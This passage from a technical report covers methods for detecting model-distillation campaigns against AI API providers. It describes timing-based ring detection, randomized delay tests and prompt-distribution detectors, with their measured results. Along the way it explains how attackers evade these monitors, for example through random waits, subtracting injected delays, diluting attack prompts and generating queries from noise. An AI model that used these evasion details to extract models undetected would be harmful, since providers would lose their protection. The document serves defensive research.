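In the development window, blind discovery picked out 46 real accounts. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests in the hour, almost all to the same model. If each request had gone to an account chosen at random, counts around 187 would have a standard deviation of about 14, so many would fall below 173 or above 201. The dispersion sum was 0.89, against about 45 for random choice, and counts this even would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The timing was also consistent with accounts taking turns, with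 a ring z-score of 53.5. The classifier labelled the group a round-robin relay, although Khilar had never tuned it on real accounts.

One of the later windows held a similar group of 56 accounts with 167 to 175 completed requests each. The planned search missed it, and Khilar found it only when he searched again among the heavier accounts, which sent between 31 and 2,000 requests in the hour. Because he chose the second search after the first one failed, the result is weaker evidence that the method works, but the counts are so close that the group itself is hard to dismiss as chance.

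Another 16 accounts made exactly 273 requests each, all at the same moments and each to a different model. They look like a benchmark that sends every question to 16 models at once, and the classifier correctly classified them as acting together rather than taking turns.

The two relays' pattern matches the round-robin mode of NewAPI, the gateway program that many relays use. Khilar doesn't claim that either group is abusive. Chutes is an open platform, where such an arrangement may be legitimate, and companies that spread work over several of their own keys produce the same patterns.

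#### What failed

Blind discovery found none of the simulated round-robin pools in any of the three windows when it searched all the real accounts. When it searched only 500 of them, it found one of the two pools in the development window, and only after the full hour. It found neither pool in the later windows. Khilar's formula had predicted that the pools would appear within 20 to 24 minutes.

The threshold of 6 did not hold across time windows either. Khilar predicted that at most 1% of random groups of real accounts would exceed it. The share was 2.5% in the development window, 0% in the next and 4% in the last. Among the heavier accounts, the top 1% of groups scored above 6.7 in the last window and above about 3 in the window before, so a threshold set to flag 1% of groups in the earlier, quieter hour would have flagged more than that in the busier one.

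Some of these alarms were arguably correct, because the random groups happened to contain accounts from the 56-account relay. Three of the ten groups with at least six relay accounts crossed the threshold, and none of the twelve groups without any did. But four of the 97 groups with only one or two relay accounts also crossed it, and those alarms are harder to explain by the relay's presence. As in his study of prompts, Khilar advises providers to set thresholds from their own past traffic and not from artificially shuffled copies.

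### How long a search takes

Even unrelated keys show small correlations by chance, and among thousands of keys these add up to patterns that can hide a real ring. Longer observation makes the chance correlations smaller. If N is the number of accounts searched, T the length of the observation and τ the time over which a key's activity stays similar to itself, the strongest chance pattern grows with √(Nτ/T). A ring appears when its strength θ exceeds κ√(Nτ/T), where κ is a correction for accounts that differ widely in activity. Solving for T gives the observation time needed:

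T* = κ²Nτ / θ².

For the 46-account group among the 891 heavier accounts in its window, κ is 3.2, τ is 5.3 seconds and θ is 6.80. The formula gives

3.2² × 891 × 5.3 / 6.80² ≈ 1,046 seconds,

which is a little over 17 minutes. Khilar gives 18, and the search first recovered the complete group, with no other accounts in it, at 20 minutes.

| Group | Accounts searched | Predicted time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
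| 46 accounts | 891 heavier accounts | 18 minutes | Found at 20 minutes |
| 46 accounts | All 3,014 | 59 minutes | Found at 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | 867 heavier accounts | 29 minutes | Found at 60 minutes |
| 56 accounts | All 3,069 | 102 minutes | Not found within the hour |

Khilar measured κ as 1.9 in his simulations, which would have made three of these four predictions wrong. The two relays were found between 2.9 and 5.9 times later than that value implied. His simulated users were too similar, whereas on Chutes the ten largest accounts sent 77 to 87% of all requests in each window. He therefore refitted κ to the one simulated ring that the search had recovered in the development window. Because T* depends on the square of κ, raising it from 1.9 to 3.2 multiplies every predicted time by about 2.8.

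Khilar made the predictions in the table after the fact, though he had fixed the new κ without using either real group. His planned test of the refitted formula was weak because, in all but one case, the formula correctly predicted that the search would find nothing within the hour. Another provider's traffic may need a different value of κ.

The formula also explains why the search found a real relay and missed the simulated pools. Finding a ring among 3,000 accounts in an hour requires a θ of at least 6.7. The simulated pools were lightly loaded, with a θ of about 2.7, so finding them would have taken about six hours.

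For a large provider, with the same noise and a ring as strong as the 46-account group, the formula gives about 33 hours for 100,000 accounts and nearly two weeks for a million. The operator would have to keep the same counter and list of keys running all that time. Anthropic says that the networks behind distillation replace banned accounts with new ones, which would interrupt the pattern. Searching only some of the accounts reduces the time in proportion to N, but the provider then needs some reason to choose those accounts.

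### Starting from a few known accounts

Seed expansion avoids the search of the whole site. Suppose an alarm based on prompts has already named 8 of a pool's 40 keys. Khilar ranks every other key by how well its timing fits these eight, using three scores:

1. a turn score, which is high for keys that are busy when the known keys are idle;
2. a hand-off score, which counts how often a request starts on one key within a second of an answer ending on another;
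3. a togetherness score, which is high for keys that are busy at the same moments as the known ones.

To choose among them without labels, he hides each known key in turn and checks which score ranks the hidden keys highest.

With 20% of the pool as the seed and 20 minutes of data, results on the two-copy live test depended heavily on the dispatcher.

| How the pool chose keys | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shuffle across an honest company's 10 keys | 1.00 |
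| Hedging | 0.98 |
| Hash of the task | 0.94 |
| Shuffle across a campaign's 40 keys | 0.92–0.95 |
| Rotation on refusal | 0.79–0.81 |
| Round-robin counter | 0.72 |
| Sticky for 60 seconds | 0.64–0.74 |

The round-robin pool is the easiest to recognise as a whole but among the hardest to expand, because each key overlaps only with its neighbours on the list. In an earlier run, the expansion ranked the keys of simulated agents no better than chance, because each agent kept one key for a whole task.

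On Chutes, the method detected keys in the simulated shuffle, company, hash and hedging pools with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 in all three windows, again within 20 minutes and from a 20% seed. It had to rank each pool's keys against 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts, and Khilar froze his code before opening the last two windows. This is the strongest result in the study, but it does not cover the slower dispatchers in the table.

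A high AUC can still leave an investigator with many honest accounts to check. With an AUC of 0.95 and 3,000 honest accounts, an average of 150 honest accounts rank above a campaign key, although a few badly ranked keys may account for most of that average. In an earlier live run with 703 keys, Khilar selected as many top-ranked keys as were left to find. All of the selected keys were correct for the company, compared with 72% for the shuffling campaign and 29% for a campaign that sent each request to its least busy key.

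The ranking also depends on the seed. When half of the seed accounts were from outside the pool, the AUC fell by 0.05 to 0.15. Khilar's prompt-based alarm flagged 12 to 31% of a simulated campaign's accounts with a precision of 94% or more, which is about the seed this method needs. But the same alarm fires on teams that run a standard maths benchmark, and expanding from those accounts would lead a provider to the rest of an honest team's accounts.

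Providers may already have good seeds. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic said in October that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, and that its safety system has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that share a payment card can also serve as seeds. Timing could connect these accounts to others that the operator bought separately, if the same dispatcher drives them all. Ten minutes of data was often enough in the live runs, so a provider could look for the rest of a pool before banning the accounts it already knows.

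Every pool in these tests ran ordinary client software. An operator who knows about the test can weaken expansion with short random waits.

### Adding small delays

In an active version of the method, the provider changes the timing slightly instead of only observing it, and looks for the effect on other keys. For each answer, the provider's system secretly chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to hold back the end of the answer by 150 milliseconds. If a worker then sends its next request on a different key, that request arrives late too. A delay on one key has no effect on the other if the two belong to unrelated users.

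Only some of the requests that follow an answer come from the worker that received it, which weakens the echo. Suppose a worker always starts again on another key within a second, and the rest of the pool starts about one request a second. Then about half of the requests in that second come from the worker, and the 150-millisecond delay shifts the average start by about 75 milliseconds. Individual start times vary much more than that, so the shift would reach four standard deviations only after about 470 answers, or about eight minutes if the pool completes one answer a second.

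The provider knows how it flipped the coins, so it can calculate the probability of a false result without assuming anything about normal traffic. It randomly reassigns the heads and tails thousands of times and counts how often the reassigned coins produce a shift as large as the real one. R. A. Fisher introduced this kind of randomisation test in the 1930s. Unlike the ring threshold, it doesn't depend on how ordinary traffic behaved in a particular hour.

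Closed-loop pools that changed keys after each answer produced clear echoes in two live runs, with z-scores of 12.6 to 17.6. None of the 50 groups of simulated users in each run had a p-value below 0.01. The relay that chose keys at random produced no echo in two of three runs, as expected. In the other run, its keys appeared linked with a p-value of 0.0015, and Khilar does not explain why. He had classed a dispatcher that favours the least busy key as sticky, but its echoes showed that about 85% of follow-up requests went back to the same key, so it was mostly pinned.

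A client can notice a 150-millisecond delay at the end of a streamed answer, because the pieces normally arrive 24 to 27 milliseconds apart. A client that measures the gap can tell heads from tails every time and subtract the delay before sending its next request. Khilar therefore also tried spreading the delay over the whole answer, at about 1.5 milliseconds per token. A client could then guess the coin flip with an AUC of only 0.55, and the echo from the pools that moved to a new key after each answer was still 11 to 13 standard deviations.

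The average answer took 76 milliseconds longer, because about half of the answers were delayed. On the overloaded server, the median time rose from 5.69 to 5.76 seconds, or 1.2%. Someone reading in a chat window would not notice the delay, because it comes after the text is already on the screen. A legitimate user's coding agent that makes 500 requests one after another would take about 38 seconds longer.

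Khilar recommends delaying only keys already under suspicion, which spares most customers. The provider must choose those keys from earlier data, before it randomizes any delays, or the probabilities are no longer exact. A ring search or a seed expansion could supply the candidates, and the delay test could then check whether the same workers move between those keys.

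## Can distillation be recognised in one account or one window of traffic?

Request timing can show that one dispatcher drives several keys, but a distiller and an honest company can use the same kind of dispatcher. To tell them apart, a provider has to look at the content of the requests.

### What distillers ask for

A distiller collects training examples of a skill, such as solving maths problems or writing code, so it sends many prompts about that skill and few about anything else. A script often writes the prompts from a common template. In Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has reported, all the accounts used one fixed prompt, and Khilar notes that this is how Anthropic linked them. Distillers also ask models to write out their reasoning, as DeepSeek's accounts did, because a student model can usually learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

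Honest customers also send traffic that looks like distillation. A tutoring company may send thousands of maths problems a day, put the same instructions before each one and ask for every step of the solution.

A distiller doesn't always need high volume either. Khilar trained small models on the questions and answers that a campaign would collect, then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One model that initially got 3.5% of the problems right gained 7.5 percentage points from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000. Another that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 examples, a number of prompts that a developer can easily send in a morning, and nothing more from 900.

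A single prompt is even less informative. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested two methods that score each prompt separately. DATE, a neural network that learns what normal text looks like, separated extraction prompts from honest ones with an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.70. In the papers that introduced these methods, DATE had scored 0.70 to 0.96 on other kinds of unusual text, and Mahalanobis distance at least 0.97. Extraction prompts are harder to spot because attackers build them from encyclopaedia sentences, exam-style questions and other ordinary text.

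### Monitors built for classifiers

Early monitors protected classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017), in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm*, designed one for decision trees on BigML, a service that hosts customers' models. A decision tree sorts an input by checking one feature at a time. The monitor estimates how much of the tree a customer could have rebuilt. It trains its own tree on the customer's queries and answers, then computes

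extraction status = 100 × IG(customer's tree) / IG(owner's tree).

Information gain (IG) measures how well a tree separates labelled examples into their categories. A customer who could build a tree as good as the owner's scores 100.

A version that needs less storage records only the range of values each customer has tried. Suppose one branch of a loan model covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes up to $40,000. If a customer's queries on that branch span ages 30 to 50 and incomes of $10,000 to $30,000, they cover half of each range, so the monitor counts a quarter of the branch as learnt.

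Kesarwani and colleagues also considered customers who pool their answers. Checking every group of five among 1,000 customers would mean building about 8 trillion trees. Their shortcut starts with the customer who has learnt most, then repeatedly adds whoever contributes most to the group, which takes 4,990 trees. In one test, after 1,000 queries from each attacker, the extraction status was 28% for one attacker, 51% for three together and 69% for five. They simulated only attackers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown, and an honest customer with many varied queries could also score highly.

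The method doesn't carry over to a language model, which has no small set of branches to cover. The provider would have to train a student model for every customer and every suspected group to estimate what each could have learnt.

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looks only at the queries. It measures the distance between each new query and the most similar earlier one by the same customer. For honest customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. The paper assumes that attackers have few real images and make the rest by altering them. One standard attack starts with 100 images of handwritten digits and doubles the set ten times, so 99.9% of its 102,400 queries are synthetic. Each new image differs from its parent by a fixed step on every pixel. With 784 pixels and a step of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them is about √784 × 0.1 = 2.8. The distances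 cluster around that value, and a Shapiro-Wilk test, which checks whether data follow a bell curve, detects this.

On handwritten digits and traffic signs, PRADA caught every attack known at the time without a false alarm. Attackers then changed how they made queries. *ES Attack* (2020) generates all its images from random noise, and PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 images the attack sent to a digit classifier. *D-ADD* (2025) explains that PRADA relies on a malicious account mixing queries from clearly different sources, such as real images and altered copies, so it is insensitive to several later attacks that copy a model's general behaviour.

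SEAT, which Zhanyuan Zhang, Yizheng Chen and David Wagner published in 2021, looks for accounts that send many similar pairs of images. It uses a network trained to give altered copies of the same image similar embeddings. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) says the method relies on extraction queries differing from benign ones in how similar they are to one another. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of honest accounts across 13 sets of images, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

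Neither method separated attackers from honest users when Liu and colleagues applied it to text with its original rules. PRADA flagged 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users, and SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of honest users. Anyone can download millions of ordinary sentences, which undermines PRADA's assumption that attackers lack natural inputs. A travel assistant's prompts may share most of their wording, which would violate its assumption that honest queries are spread out evenly.

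Extraction prompts can also be more or less alike than honest ones. Prompts built from a template are more alike, while sentences from all over Wikipedia can be less alike than the film reviews an honest customer submits. When Liu and colleagues let an adapted version of SEAT raise an alarm for unusually high or unusually low similarity, its average detection rate rose from 34% to 78%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 13%.

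### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues propose a test that scores a window, meaning a batch of prompts from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The test uses only the text of the prompts and needs no examples of attacks.

1. A small public model converts past honest prompts into embeddings.
2. The provider draws two random batches of these prompts, measures the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. The threshold is the value that 95% of the distances fall below.
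3. For a new window, the provider measures the distance to each of 20 random batches of past prompts, all the same size as the window, and averages the results.
4. It flags the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a general measure of how much two collections differ:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y).

x and x′ are two past prompts, y and y′ are two prompts from the window, and E means the average over all such pairs. The kernel k measures how alike two prompts are. It is 1 if their embeddings are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Liu and colleagues use k = exp(−d² / 2s²), where d is the distance between the embeddings and s sets how quickly k falls with distance. They average k over four values of s, chosen as multiples of a typical distance between honest prompts.

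If the window resembles past traffic, prompts from the two collections are as alike as prompts within each, and the terms cancel. In a toy example, each embedding is a single number, s is 1, and three past prompts lie at 0 (a recipe), 2 (a cover letter) and 4 (a maths problem). One new window holds prompts at 0, 1 and 4, and another holds three maths problems at 4, 4 and 5.

| | Honest window (0, 1, 4) | Campaign window (4, 4, 5) |
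|---|---|---|
| Similarity among past prompts | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| Similarity within the window | 0.471 | 0.825 |
| Similarity between past prompts and the window | 0.388 | 0.321 |
| MMD² | 0.09 | 0.58 |

The campaign window scores higher mainly because its prompts are so similar. No single prompt is unusual, since past traffic also contains a maths problem at 4. These averages include each prompt's match with itself, which Liu and colleagues leave out. Leaving those matches out changes the averages noticeably with three prompts but hardly at all with 1,500.

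### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues took attack prompts from four published extraction methods and paired them with 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic.

| Extraction method | Attack prompts | Honest prompts | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-Efficient-Med | Generated medical questions | Medical questions from the public log of ChatGPT conversations that Khilar also used | 1 |
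| Model Leeching | Reading-comprehension questions in a template | The same kind of questions without the template | 1 |
| MeaeQ | Selected Wikipedia text | Posts checked for hate speech, news stories, two sets of film reviews | 4 |
| BERT-API | Random words or sentences from Wikipedia | Film reviews, sentence pairs, two sets of questions | 8 |

They set aside a fifth of the honest prompts to measure false alarms and used windows of 1,500 prompts. Some windows contained only attack prompts. Others mixed 5% to 50% attack prompts with honest ones, as when a provider pools several customers' traffic. They also adapted six other methods to the same embeddings and set their thresholds from honest traffic.

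| Method | What it measures | False alarms | Detection, 5% attack prompts | Detection, 10% | Detection, all attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference from past batches | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Average distance from the centre of past prompts | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | Share of similar pairs | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| DATE | Average oddness of the text | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
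| Pseudo-class energy | Distance from clusters of past prompts | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| CAP | How much of the range of subjects the prompts cover | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | Distances between nearest prompts | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

MMD's false-alarm rate is lower than the roughly 5% expected from a threshold that 95% of honest comparisons fall below. The threshold comes from single comparisons, whereas a window's score is an average of 20, which fluctuates less. With one comparison per window, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%. The detection rate at a 5% attack share was then 56.4%, so MMD's lead over most other methods doesn't depend on the averaging.

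At a 5% share, the average was 59%, but results varied widely between pairs. MMD caught every window at that share for Model Leeching, whose template is distinctive, but only 4% of windows when attackers sent Wikipedia sentences and honest users sent questions from either of two reading-comprehension sets.

Mixing in honest traffic weakens the signal quickly. If a share r of the window comes from the campaign, the window's average embedding moves r times as far from normal as it would in a pure campaign window, so MMD² is r² times as large. At a 5% share, MMD² is 1/400 of its full value. Larger windows help because chance variation in MMD² is roughly inversely proportional to window size. On five of the pairs, raising the window from 100 to 1,500 prompts raised detection from 1.2% to 74.4% at a 5% share, and from 4.8% to 93.6% at a 10% share.

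At the average volumes in Anthropic's September report, one of Alibaba's accounts would take a little over three days to fill a 1,500-prompt window, one of Zhipu's would take five or six, and Moonshot's relayed traffic would take about 270. A provider could fill the window sooner by pooling accounts, but an alarm would then not show which account was responsible.

The past traffic used as a baseline must also be free of attack prompts. When Liu and colleagues put attack prompts into 1% of it, detection of windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows and only 0.3% of windows with a 5% attack share, because the baseline then had the same mixture as the attack windows and the honest ones looked unusual.

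These results apply to a single account only if honest customers resemble the provider's overall traffic. In each of the 14 pairs, the past prompts and the honest test prompts come from the same dataset, so a simulated honest user might send film reviews to a service that has received only film reviews. On a real API, an insurer that sends only claims differs from the average of all customers, perhaps as much as a distiller does. The provider could compare the insurer's traffic with its past traffic, but, as with CUSUM, that doesn't work for new accounts.

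### The same test on weekly chat traffic

Khilar's MMD test fired on 11.6% of the campaign-free weeks in his ChatGPT log, against a target of 1%. At that rate, it would raise about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years. He tested 24 weeks and set each week's threshold from the previous eight. The true rate is uncertain with so few weeks, but chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference from Liu and colleagues' result, a 0.3% false alarm rate with a threshold that allowed 5%.

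The two studies differ mainly in how they drew their windows of honest traffic. Liu and colleagues split each dataset at random, so past and test windows have the same mix of subjects apart from sampling noise. Khilar compared actual weeks, and people's interests change from week to week.

A small, harmless change in what people ask about can push MMD² over its threshold. Suppose k is 1 for two prompts on the same subject and 0 otherwise, so MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between the subjects' shares in the two batches. If 30% of honest prompts are about code and 70% are about something else, 95% of random comparisons between batches of 1,500 prompts score below about 0.0016. If a coding course then starts and the share of code rises to 36%, MMD² becomes about 0.06² + 0.06² = 0.0072, more than four times the threshold. A rise of three points would be enough to reach the threshold,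 compared with about nine points for batches of 150 prompts. Larger windows therefore help the test find diluted campaigns but also make it more sensitive to harmless changes.

The number of active accounts also varies from week to week, and weeks with fewer accounts produce noisier scores, whereas every window in Liu and colleagues' experiments had a fixed size. One person's prompts tend to arrive together and on related subjects, so real weeks vary more than samples of the same number of prompts drawn independently.

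Liu and colleagues acknowledge that honest traffic may drift and advise providers to recalibrate regularly on recent traffic. Khilar recalibrated thresholds each week, but this was not enough to keep false alarms near the target.

The test also caught fewer campaigns on this log. Khilar's simulated campaigns made up between 14% and 50% of each week's accounts. The test caught 60% of campaigns that sent maths problems and 32% of those that sent coding problems. It caught about 1% of campaigns that sent a broad mixture of instructions, because their traffic resembles the general public's. He counted a detection only if the same week raised no alarm without the campaign.

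He also set the threshold with hindsight, so that exactly 1% of the campaign-free test weeks exceeded it. The test then caught 58% of the maths campaigns, almost as many as before. A provider can't do this because it doesn't know how next week's honest traffic will score.

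## Can a distillation campaign spread over many accounts be found from its prompts?

A positive MMD test shows that a week's prompts are unusual, but not which accounts sent the unusual ones. In the same October 2026 study, Khilar built another detector that keeps the accounts separate. It looks for a group of accounts whose prompts differ from normal traffic in the same direction, even when no single account differs enough to stand out. He assumes that the operator has hidden every payment, network and device link between the accounts, so the provider can use only the prompts.

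### From prompts to a candidate group

The detector takes one week of traffic at a time. A small public model turns each prompt into an embedding, and the detector condenses each account's prompts into a topic fingerprint. To do this, it lays 300 random waves across the space of embeddings. For a wave ω, an account that sent prompts x₁ to xₙ gets

ρ(ω) = e^(−iω·x₁) + … + e^(−iω·xₙ).

Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on where the prompt falls on the wave. Arrows for prompts on one subject point roughly the same way and add up, while arrows for prompts on scattered subjects mostly cancel. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with a recipe at 0, a cover letter at 2 and a maths problem at 4, and ω is 1. An account that sends one of each gets a total of length 0.17, out of a possible 3. An account that sends three maths problems, at 4, 4 and 5, gets 2.68.

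The second account would get the same total in a week when everybody was asking about maths, so the detector has to remove what is normal. It converts the fingerprint ρ to

y = Σ^(−1/2) (ρ − nμ) / √n,

where n is the account's number of prompts, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of a single prompt's contribution over the four preceding weeks. This is the scaling of the Mahalanobis distance, which statisticians call whitening. An account that sends ordinary prompts ends up with 600 numbers (two per wave) that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1, however many prompts it sent and however popular its subjects are.

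The detector then compares every pair of accounts a and b:

C(a, b) = (yₐ · y_b) / 600.

This is positive if both accounts depart from normal traffic in the same direction, and close to zero if their departures are unrelated. When a and b are the same account, it measures how far that account departs from normal traffic. An ordinary account scores about 1.

The results form a square table with one row and one column per account. Its leading eigenvector, the strongest pattern in the table, gives each account a weight. The detector's candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that holds half of the total weight. All this takes about 0.2 seconds for a few hundred accounts on one graphics processor.

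### Hollowing the table

One honest user with a narrow interest can dominate the leading eigenvector. Suppose accounts A, B and C belong to a campaign that sends maths problems, and account D belongs to a student who asks only about chemistry.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 |

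Each campaign account looks ordinary on its own, with a score of 1 on the diagonal, and only the off-diagonal entries of 0.6 connect the accounts. D, the student, holds 97% of the leading eigenvector's weight (measured by squared entries), so the candidate group contains only D.

An account's size is the square root of its diagonal score. Hollowing divides each off-diagonal entry by the sizes of its two accounts and deletes the diagonal. D has a size of 2, so its entries shrink from 0.2 to 0.1.

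| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A, B and C now hold about 33% of the weight each, and D holds 2%. The candidate group includes only two of the three campaign accounts because two are enough to reach half of the weight.

Khilar also subtracts the week's average fingerprint from every account before he builds the table. Without this step, changes across the whole week's traffic dominated the hollowed table, and the detector raised false alarms in 8.4% of tests with no campaign. Because hollowing compares directions and ignores sizes, it also helps against campaigns that pad their traffic with ordinary prompts.

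### Scoring the group at two scales

Every table has a leading eigenvector, so the detector always finds a candidate group, even in a week without a campaign. To decide whether the group is suspicious, it computes

T = ln(S_coarse) − ln(S_fine).

S measures how concentrated the group's pooled prompts are. It is 1 for independent prompts drawn from normal traffic and higher for prompts that cluster. Coarse S treats prompts on the same broad subject as alike, and fine S counts only near-copies. T is the natural log of coarse S divided by fine S. A group with a coarse S of 60 and a fine S of 2 has a T of ln 30, or 3.4. If its fine S is 20 because the accounts keep sending nearly the same text, T is only 1.1. In one of Khilar's tests with 250 accounts, T exceeded 3.28 in 1% of samples with no campaign.

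The detector responds to any group that concentrates on a subject other users rarely ask about, whatever the reason, so it also flags honest benchmark runs. He chose its score because he expected distillers to remove duplicates from their prompts and honest groups to repeat themselves, but his experiments contradicted this. When the campaign sent four rephrasings of each maths problem, the detection rate fell only from 88% to 80%. The detector also caught 94% of campaigns that used school maths questions written by people, compared with 79% of campaigns that used machine-generated ones.

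The score's main advantage is that the same threshold works from week to week. Changes in traffic or in the number of accounts affect both halves of the ratio and largely cancel out. A simpler test, which measures how concentrated the week's prompts are as a whole, ranked maths campaigns better, with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.88 for the two-scale score. But it raised false alarms in 4.1% of campaign-free weeks, and the two-scale score was the only test to stay below the 1% target.

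### The benign-coordination barrier

A detector that searches for coordinated groups will also find honest ones, such as students with a shared homework deadline or a company whose scripts send one template from several accounts.

A campaign is detectable only if it scores above what Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. The barrier is based on the score of the most distinctive group of honest accounts in each week without a campaign. With a false-alarm target of 1%, it is the level that this weekly score exceeds in only 1% of those weeks.

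This definition comes close to restating what a threshold is, as Khilar admits, but it is useful because the barrier depends only on honest traffic. A provider can therefore estimate the barrier before it has seen a campaign. The same 50 accounts could be easy to detect on a service with varied customers but undetectable on one used mostly by maths tutors.

The number of honest groups matters as well as their behaviour. If their scores are independent and a week contains ν honest groups on average, a campaign must outscore all but a fraction of about 0.01/ν of them to be detected. With 20 groups a week, that is all but one in 2,000. Khilar treats the formula only as a rough guide because, contrary to the formula, the threshold for the two-scale score stayed roughly flat in his real data as he added accounts.

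He also simulated users of an image classifier. Campaigns of 10,000 queries, spread over 20 of 100 accounts, were detected every time when the other users acted independently. When he added clusters of ten honest accounts that sent half of their queries to one narrow region, a single cluster in the window reduced detection to zero. The clusters scored 83 to 159 for concentration, compared with 26 to 30 for the campaigns.

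A campaign slightly below the barrier may still be detectable over several weeks. The best possible test takes about ln(1/α)/D weeks on average, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm and D measures how much weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. For α = 1% and D = 0.5, that is about nine weeks. This assumes that the campaign doesn't change and that weeks are independent.

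### Results on WildChat

Khilar tested the detector on WildChat, the ChatGPT log described earlier. Treating each scrambled network address as an account merges people who share a connection and splits a person who uses several into separate accounts.

He developed the method on about a million prompts from April 2023 to April 2024, using the last 24 weeks for testing. Each campaign's 50 accounts replaced honest ones and together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, or 33 each. He made design choices after seeing results on those 24 weeks, so the results are probably too favourable. He therefore froze the method and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024.

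That run compared three versions of the detector. The two-scale test takes its candidate group from the plain table, and hollowed selection takes it from the hollowed table. Multi-outlier selection uses up to 20 eigenvectors of the hollowed table that rise above random noise, scores a group for each, and keeps the highest score.

| 17 untouched weeks | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
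|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 64–252 accounts | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Maths campaigns caught | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Campaigns of random real prompts caught | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False alarms, all 260–469 active accounts | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Maths campaigns caught | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Testing accounts one at a time caught almost nothing in the development weeks, so looking at groups of accounts improves detection a lot. Detection rates with a second embedding model were 86% to 100%, but that model is closely related to the first, so this isn't an independent check.

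The high detection rates apply to maths, which makes up a small part of ordinary chat. In the development weeks, the two-scale test caught 62% of campaigns that sent coding problems, 12% of those built from real users' prompts on one narrow subject, and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions. Results also varied with the random draw of prompts and accounts, with detection rates of 79%, 85%, 88% and 93% in four runs of the same type of maths campaign.

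The false-alarm rates are again based on few weeks. For the smaller groups of accounts, false alarms occurred in only two or three of the 17 weeks.

When the two-scale test raised an alarm in the development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 6 to 16 of the campaign's 50 accounts (12% to 31%). In the later weeks, hollowed and multi-outlier selection flagged about half of the campaign's accounts. An investigator would have a short list to start from but would still have to find the rest.

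Khilar wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments. 75 were correct, 30 were partly correct, 74 were wrong and 5 could not be tested. He published the whole list, including the failures, which is unusual and makes the positive results easier to trust. The predictions have no outside timestamp, though, so readers have to take his word that he wrote them first.

### Campaigns among thousands of accounts

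The campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, but 50 accounts would be 0.05% of a service with 100,000 active accounts. To test smaller shares, Khilar kept the 50-account maths campaign fixed and added honest accounts from other weeks of the year. He set the thresholds with hindsight, so that exactly 1% of the campaign-free tests exceeded them.

| Accounts | Campaign's share | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
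|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 0% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 3% | 100% |

The campaign remained distinctive at every size. When Khilar computed the two-scale score on the correct 50 accounts, they always exceeded the threshold. The first two detectors failed because they selected the wrong accounts. With 10,000 accounts, the hollowed table had three patterns stronger than the campaign's, and hollowed selection uses only the strongest.

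Random noise was not the obstacle at these sizes. In theory, a group of K accounts rises above the noise in a table of A accounts if their average similarity exceeds

√(A / 600) / K.

By this formula, a campaign of 50 accounts among 10,000 needs an average similarity of 0.08 to stand out from noise, and the campaign's accounts had 0.61. Among a million accounts it would need 0.82, so it would no longer be detectable. A campaign of 273 accounts, the number Anthropic reported for Zhipu, would need only 0.15. A large campaign could still stand out from noise at a large provider, but it would have to be distinguished from many more groups of honest accounts.

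The perfect or near-perfect results for multi-outlier selection depend on thresholds set in hindsight. With thresholds from past traffic, the method's best version raised false alarms 5% of the time, five times the target, among 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. It caught 53% to 100% of the maths campaigns, and 54% to 73% of the accounts it flagged belonged to a campaign. At the false-alarm rate Khilar measured on whole weeks, it would flag about 160 honest accounts a week on a service with 100,000 accounts.

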